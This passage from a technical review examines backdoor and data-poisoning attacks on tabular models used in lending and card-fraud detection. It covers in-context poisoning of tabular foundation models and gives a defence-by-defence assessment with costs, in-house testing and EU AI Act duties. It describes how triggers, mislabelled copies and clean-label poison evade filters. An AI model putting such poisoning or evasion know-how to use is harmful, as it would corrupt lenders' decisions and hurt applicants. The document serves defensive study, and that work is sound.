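The same arithmetic probably explains the reported failure of Beatrix, which checks how features in the internal representation occur together. Beatrix also measures each class against the median and the MAD, and it flags a model when the natural logarithm of its score exceeds 2. For 11 of the 12 two-class models, *CatBack* lists a value of −0.3938 or −0.3939, and the logarithm of 0.6745 is −0.3938. These results therefore don't show how well the attack hides. Pleiter and colleagues point to a detector that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis designed for two classes, but didn't test it on their tables.

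### Is success on the card-fraud data inflated?

In the card-fraud data, 99.8% of payments are genuine. A fraudster would choose "genuine" as the target class, and *CatBack* reports success rates of 99.86–99.98% for this target at a 1% poisoning rate. But a clean model would also classify about 99.8% of all payments as genuine. If the researchers included genuine payments when they calculated the success rate, the backdoor may have had almost no effect.

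The paper doesn't state that the test left out payments already in the target class, and it appears to have included them. A test set of one-fifth of the data would contain roughly 115 frauds. A single failure among these would lower the success rate to 99.1%, so one test on frauds alone could not produce 99.86%. The 99.86% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many frauds the trigger would hide.

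The opposite attack, with "fraud" as the target, succeeded 99.7–99.99% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, whereas a clean model would put only about 0.2% of payments in that class. This shows that the models learned the trigger, but an attacker could use it only to have genuine payments blocked. The AutoML result and the published defence scores also use "fraud" as the target.

The classes are less imbalanced in the other tables, so the problem is smaller there. In the census data, the larger class contains 76% of people, and attacks targeting that class had success rates of 91–99%.

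### A defence that works with boosted trees

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, designed a filter for models that separate malicious from harmless files or network traffic. The filter needs no trusted data and works with any type of model. They assume a clean-label attacker who can add only harmless records, marked with a trigger, so that the model later accepts malicious records with the same trigger. The defender therefore treats all the malicious training records as clean and searches only the harmless class for poisoned records.

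The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a decision tree on part of the data and use it to pick the most important columns.
2. Group the harmless records by their values in those columns, using a method that finds dense clusters of any shape.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious records.
4. Measure the model's loss on every other cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, and retrain. Repeat until 80% of the clusters are in the training set.
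5. Discard the remaining clusters, or "patch" them by replacing their important columns with values from the accepted records.

Poisoned records share the trigger's values, so they tend to form small clusters of their own. A model that hasn't yet trained on these clusters usually fits them badly, so the defence leaves them until last. The researchers first tried training a separate model for each cluster, but some tables had more than 1,000 clusters. Adding clusters in batches takes far fewer training runs.

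They tested the filter on network traffic data with 1,152 columns, grouping records by only 4 of them, and on malware data with 2,351 columns, grouping records by only 16. The models were gradient-boosted trees for the traffic and LightGBM for the malware. The attack success rates in the table count only malicious records that a clean model would have caught.

| Data | Poisoning rate | No defence | Clusters discarded | Clusters patched |
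|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic | 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 11% |
| Traffic | 1% | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Traffic | 5% | 80% | 0% | 11% |
| Malware | 0.5% | 25% | 6% | 26% |
| Malware | 1% | 34% | 7% | 25% |
| Malware | 2% | 59% | 21% | 68% |
| Malware | 4% | 99% | 6% | – |

Discarding the suspicious clusters stopped most of the attacks, but it also removed genuine records. On the traffic data, the F1 score for detecting malicious traffic ranged from 86% to 97%. Patching kept it between 91% and 95%. On the malware data, patching gave little or no protection.

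A more selective version discarded only clusters whose loss changed unusually after the model trained on them. On the traffic data, this kept the F1 score at about 97%, but the attack still succeeded 30–53% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.5% or more. On the malware data, it did at least as well as discarding a fixed share in nearly every test, with attack success rates of 6–7%. Each malware figure averages only a few runs, so small differences mean little.

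The filter was less effective against a trigger that imitated genuine traffic, leaving 31–65% of the poisoned records in place after the 80% cut-off. This attack was also weaker, with a success rate of 30–62% against an undefended model.

The same filter did badly with neural networks. On the traffic data, it left 11–32% of the poison in place and reduced the F1 score to between 46% and 65%. For comparison, the researchers tried Selective Amnesia, a repair that makes a neural network forget its task and then retrains it on trusted data. With trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%. With 1%, the repair didn't prevent the attack.

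The filter's main weakness is the choice of columns. Severi and colleagues argue that a trigger usually has to involve important columns to work. Pleiter and colleagues found no consistent link between a column's importance and the trigger's success across datasets, and with 3% poison even the least effective columns nearly always made a working trigger. In the loan table, the decision tree might select income and missed payments and leave out purpose, term and housing status. If the trigger used the omitted columns, the 300 poisoned records would be spread among ordinary borrowers instead of forming a cluster.

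Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mix important and unimportant columns. They expect this to make the attack less effective, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test false labels or records that vary as much as CatBack's, so the good results apply to a narrower threat than a lender may face.

### Models that read the table when they predict

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developer has trained on many tables, most of them artificial. The lender gives it labelled loans together with a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. A poisoned record can therefore affect the next prediction. If the model reads directly from a table in daily use, the attacker can delete the record afterwards.

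*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the simplest attack of this kind. It has no trigger and targets one known application, which the attacker copies into the table with the wrong label. The tests used 30 two-class datasets and gave the model at most 2,400 labelled records to read. Of the predictions that were correct without the attack, one mislabelled copy of the target changed 53% for the model TabICL and 65% for the model TabPFN. Three copies changed 94% and 97%.

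The results varied widely between datasets. On one set of credit data, a single copy changed only 3% of TabICL's predictions and 15% of TabPFN's. With three copies, the figures rose to 90% and 73%.

The false label caused the effect, not the duplication. When Alparslan gave the copies their true label instead, only one correct prediction in the whole study became wrong. A genuine duplicate with the true label also protected an application against a single falsely labelled copy.

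Ordinary trained models are vulnerable to the same attack. One false copy changed 99% of correct predictions for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 52% for CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model. It changed only 2% for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the columns, but that model was also the least accurate without an attack. Unlike the foundation models, all three have to be retrained before the copy has any effect.

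Measuring overall performance wouldn't reveal the attack, because the AUC on other records changed by no more than 0.001 on average. The defender can instead check, before each prediction, for records identical to the new application in every column. This check found every false copy and raised an alarm for 2% of ordinary applications. However, Alparslan chose the most conspicuous form of the attack, and a copy with one figure slightly changed would pass the check.

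In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the labelled records that tabular foundation models read. With ten poisoned records among 2,000, the attack success rate was 96–100% for TabPFN and TabICL on two network traffic datasets. The main trigger set several columns ten standard deviations above their averages, so a range check would probably have caught it.

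The attack succeeded 0% of the time against XGBoost, but the researchers trained XGBoost only on the clean version of the data, so this result doesn't show that boosted trees are more robust. In the *CatBack* tests, where XGBoost was trained on poisoned data, a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for the attack to succeed at least 93% of the time.

Poisoning without a particular target did much less harm. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels of the records closest on average to all the others. This lowered the accuracy of three foundation models by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers suggest giving these central records less weight as a possible defence, but leave testing it to future work.

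## What a business can use on its own tables

A lender that uses gradient-boosted trees can rule out many published defences without testing them, because its model has no neurons and predicts only two classes. One loan in ten ends in default, the lender learns the outcome months or years after the application, and it regularly retrains the model on a growing table. A card-fraud team is in a similar position, but its positive cases are much rarer and it gets its labels when customers dispute a payment.

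Most defences don't fit these conditions because researchers built them for other settings. NIST notes that most target convolutional image networks and backdoors with a fixed trigger. Tekeste and colleagues likewise acknowledge that research on images and language largely shaped their survey's classification.

### Which defences fit

The table shows what each defence requires and whether the lender could use it. "Estimate" means the defender must guess how many records are poisoned, and "upper limit" means a guarantee holds only up to a stated number of poisoned records.

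| Defence | Neural network | Trusted data | Control of training | More than two classes | Known poisoning rate | Use on the loan table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance filters, Isolation Forest | No | No | No | No | Estimate | As published, but they miss triggers made of common values |
| Neighbour label check | No | Some | No | No | No | After adaptation: send mismatches to a reviewer, because automatic relabelling would erase many defaults |
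| Reject on Negative Impact | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | After adaptation: test whole batches, because one row in 30,000 changes almost nothing |
| Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SPECTRE | Yes | No | For a trial network | No | Estimate for most | After adaptation: train a network just for filtering |
| Cluster filter by Severi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | As published: search the "repaid" rows; tested only with true labels |
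| Influence search by Khaddaj and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | After adaptation: tested only on images, with 100,000 training runs |
| TRIM, iTrim | No | No | Yes | No | TRIM only | Not usable: designed to predict numbers, and likely to keep backdoor rows |
| ABL, DBD, PDB, TR | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | No | No | Not usable: they change how a network trains |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, bagging | No | No | Yes | No | Upper limit | As published, with boosted trees as voters; each voter sees few defaults |
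| RAB, differential privacy | No | No | Yes | No | Upper limit | Not usable: covering 300 rows takes too much noise |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not usable: both classes always get the same score |
| Meta Neural Analysis | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | After adaptation: use boosted trees as the comparison models |
| STRIP, Scale-Up | No | A few rows at most | No | No | No | Not usable: there is no sensible way to blend or multiply categories |
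| Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not usable: trees have nothing to prune or fine-tune |
| Search for identical rows | No | No | No | No | No | As published, against exact copies only |

Training a network just to filter the table may be wasted effort, because results on tables have varied. NIST cites an earlier study by Severi and colleagues in which Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. NIST also mentions a filter that works with trees. It trains several models and measures how much their predictions for each record vary, and it was effective in network intrusion detection. On loans, the predictions would probably vary most for borderline applicants, so many of the flagged rows would be genuine.

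Meta Neural Analysis requires training thousands of comparison models, which NIST considers its main limitation. This is less of a problem for boosted trees. If each model takes one second to train, 2,000 take 33 minutes. But the lender needs clean data to train them, so the method is better suited to checking a model bought from someone else than one trained on the lender's own suspect table.

Regular retraining matters for the voting ensembles because their certificates count all the attacker's rows in the table, including those that arrived before the last training run. A group of applicants that adds 25 rows a month will have added 300 after a year. If the lender trains only on the last three years of loans, the group can have at most 900 rows in the table.

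### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned rows and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. On the lender's 30,000 applications, the result depends on how many rows the attacker controls:

| Poisoned rows | Poisoned rows flagged | Genuine rows flagged | Share of flagged rows that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| 30 | 27 | 300 | 8% |
| 300 | 270 | 297 | 48% |

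Even if nobody has attacked the lender, its staff must review 300 good records, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each. The lender should save the reviewers' decisions so that staff don't have to review the same rows again at every retraining.

Deleting the flagged rows without a review may cost more than reviewing them. Filters tend to flag unusual rows, and defaults are unusual, so the 300 flagged rows may include more than the 30 or so defaults expected if both classes were flagged at the same rate. If half of them are defaults, the lender loses 150 of its 3,000 default records, or 5%. Suppose the model then misses one more defaulter in every hundred. With 3,000 would-be defaulters among next year's applicants, the lender would make 30 more bad loans. At a loss of €5,000 each, they would cost €150,000, whereas reviewing 300 rows at €15 each costs €4,500.

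The problem is worse for fraud. Among a million payments with 2,000 frauds, a filter with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 10,000 payments as poisoned. If 400 of those are real frauds that look odd, deleting the flagged rows removes a fifth of the fraud examples the model could learn from.

The lender could instead keep the flagged rows and give them less weight in training. The model can then still learn something from the genuine defaults among them, but this may not remove a backdoor. If one branch of a tree contains only the attacker's rows, its prediction will still lean towards "repaid", even at the lower weight.

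Checking rows one at a time can miss a clean-label attack, so reviewers should also look at flagged rows in groups and ask what they have in common, including where they came from.

### Controls outside the model

To do that, they need to know each row's source. The lender can store the branch, broker or supplier that sent the row, the date it arrived, the account that wrote it and any later changes. These fields stay out of the model's inputs. The lender can also compute a hash of each approved version of the table and keep it where people who edit the table can't reach it. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the table since its approval, but not that the data was genuine when it arrived.

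NIST suggests protecting training data with records of provenance (where the data came from), integrity checks and ordinary access controls, but gives no figures for how much these measures help. Access controls work against an intruder, or an employee who has no reason to edit loan records, but they can't keep out customers and suppliers, who are supposed to send data. The lender could limit how many rows any one customer or supplier adds before someone looks at the batch. The tests on language models support limiting the number of rows rather than their share of the table.

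The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reached a similar view in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). It considered conventional controls very effective for information systems but found that machine learning needs additional ones. It described these as "not validated in depth" and warned that some could reduce a model's performance.

#### Leaving out one supplier

The lender can also check whether one supplier's rows have taught the model something strange:

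1. Train one model on the whole table and another without the supplier's rows.
2. Copy the applications of 500 known defaulters and write each combination of loan purpose, term and housing status into them.
3. For each combination, compare how many of the defaulters the two models approve.
4. Repeat the comparison, leaving out an equally large random set of rows from other sources, to see how much the approval rates vary anyway.

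With ten purposes, two terms and four housing statuses, there are 80 combinations and 40,000 applications for each model to assess. Suppose that for tenants with 60-month home-improvement loans, the model trained on all the data approves 95% of the defaulters, and the model trained without the supplier's rows approves 42%. If leaving out random rows instead never changes the rate by more than five points, the lender should investigate the supplier.

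This check compares two models, so unlike Neural Cleanse it works with two classes. It also tests the supplier's rows together with the lender's own, and a backdoor may be stronger in the combined data.

The check has several weaknesses. The lender has to guess which columns the trigger uses. If there are 20 columns with five values each, testing every set of three means checking 142,500 combinations, and some will differ by chance. The check could still miss a numerical shift like the one in CatBack, or poison that came through two suppliers. A large difference may also be innocent, because the supplier may be the lender's only source of genuine loans of a certain kind. Reject on Negative Impact makes a similar comparison for single emails, but its results are mixed and are only indirect evidence for this check.

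#### A trusted test set and later outcomes

A trusted test set should contain loans that staff have checked and that never enter training. Loans that predate a supplier's first delivery are a good choice for testing that supplier's data. The lender should select defaults separately, because a random sample contains too few. If a model approves about half of the defaulters, the lender needs about 96 defaults to measure that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 384 to measure it to within five. A random sample would need around 960 loans to include 96 defaults.

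According to NIST, attacks that lower overall accuracy usually show up in standard performance measures, so even a simple test set helps detect them. The test set won't reveal a backdoor unless the lender adds possible triggers to the applications in it. It must also be free of poisoned records.

An attacker can exploit labels that are assigned before the real outcome is known. Suppose the lender labels a 60-month loan "repaid" if the borrower hasn't missed a payment in the first 12 months. A dishonest borrower can earn that label with a year of payments and then stop. The lender should check old labels again, for example after 24 and 36 months, and calculate what share of the "repaid" loans from each source, such as a broker, later defaulted. If the usual figure is 3% and one broker's is 30%, the lender has a reason to investigate, whether the cause is poisoning or bad lending. Fraud teams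 can do the same with payments that customers dispute after a model has been trained on them as genuine.

Later outcomes are especially valuable against subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies labels for a whole group of similar records, such as young tenants. This attack needs no trigger and works on tables. NIST cites a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that some such attacks are impossible to defend against. Later repayments can show that the labels were wrong because they add information that wasn't in the original table, but they can't expose a clean-label attack by borrowers who really do repay.

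### Testing a defence in-house

A lender can test a defence on its own data by planting a harmless marker in a copy of the table. The marker is a combination of values that is rare in the real data. The test needs an environment with no connection to the model in use, and the lender should delete the marked data and models afterwards. Because the copy contains real applicants' details, it needs the same access controls as the original.

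The lender first fixes the defence's settings without looking at the marker, as it would have to in a real attack. It then trains four models, with and without the marked rows and with and without the defence. Training on older loans and testing on newer ones imitates regular retraining. The following results are invented:

| Training table | Defence | Marked defaulters approved | Ordinary defaulters recognised | Good borrowers approved |
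|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked copy | None | 42% | 60% | 95% |
| Unmarked copy | Filter | 44% | 55% | 95% |
| Marked copy | None | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Marked copy | Filter | 61% | 54% | 95% |

"Marked defaulters" are test applications with the marker added. Suppose the filter also flagged 180 of the 300 marked training rows and 290 genuine rows.

- Detection: the filter found 60% of the marked rows, and 38% of the rows it flagged were marked.
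- Residual effect: without the filter, the marker raised approvals by 53 points (95 − 42). With the filter, it still raised them by 17 points (61 − 44).
- Cost without an attack: on the unmarked copy, the filter reduced the share of ordinary defaulters that the model recognised from 60% to 55%.

This filter removed about two thirds of the effect, but it would cause the lender to miss more defaulters every year, even if nobody attacked. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. If the lender expects one attack in a hundred years, it would probably do better to review suspicious batches.

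The lender should repeat the test with several random seeds, because chance can change the results considerably. It should also use different kinds of marker, such as a single rare value, a combination of common values, and a small shift in several numerical columns, and test each with both false and true labels. With these three markers, three numbers of marked rows (say 30, 100 and 300), both kinds of label and five seeds, the lender needs 90 training runs on marked tables, plus ten on unmarked ones. If boosted trees take a minute per run, all 100 runs would finish in under two hours.

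A failed test is more informative than a successful one. If a defence can't remove a marker that the lender planted itself, the lender shouldn't rely on it. Even if the defence removes the marker, an adaptive attacker may still find a trigger that gets past it.

### How seriously businesses take poisoning

Practitioners have named poisoning as a concern for several years, but the surveys contain little about lenders. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations, and poisoning was the attack on machine learning that concerned the organisations most, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). That paper also reports its own survey of 139 practitioners.

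Their participants reported some real cases of poisoning and of adversarial examples. But ordinary security problems, such as access control and stolen computing resources, were also common and seemed to worry them more. Organisations that had experienced attacks, or expected to become a target, had more defences in place. When participants dismissed an attack as irrelevant, they often did so because their application made it infeasible. That can be a sound reason. For example, a lender that trains only on its own verified records is less exposed to poisoned data from a supplier than one that buys loan portfolios.

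Only 5% of the participants worked in finance or insurance. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolbox that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to them. The sample may therefore be more aware of these attacks than practitioners in general, although only 29% said they knew about attacks on machine learning.

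*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much smaller survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 cybersecurity conference. Of the eight with experience of neural networks, five chose poisoned training data as the most likely form of attack. Concern was associated with an education in security but not in machine learning. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but it fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that prior knowledge increases concern. A lender therefore has little reason to be reassured if its data scientists have never worried about poisoning.

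### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require some lenders to consider poisoning. According to the Bank of Finland's summary, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's examples include scores for consumer credit and mortgages. A system that only monitors existing loans is outside this category. But a credit-scoring system stays high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud, according to the law firm William Fry's account of the Commission's draft guidelines.

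Paragraph 5 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data and tampering with pretrained components. The paragraph doesn't name any particular defence, and it requires solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks. A lender with boosted trees would therefore have little reason to adopt a repair method for neural networks just to comply.

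Paragraph 4 adds that if a system continues to learn while in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. A loan model can create this kind of feedback loop by rejecting certain applicants, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid and can't include those outcomes in retraining.

These requirements apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, a date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For private lenders' systems already in use by then, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Routine retraining on new loans may not count as such a change, but replacing the trees with a neural network probably would. The regulation also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential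 requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This applies only as far as the system's official declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. It is likely to matter more to a company that sells scoring software than to a lender that builds its own.

There is still little official guidance on what would be sufficient. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). NIST's classification can help a lender choose measures to consider, but NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and says that backdoor defences need more research. Until a cybersecurity standard is published,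 a lender could document its data sources, its in-house tests and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each defence.
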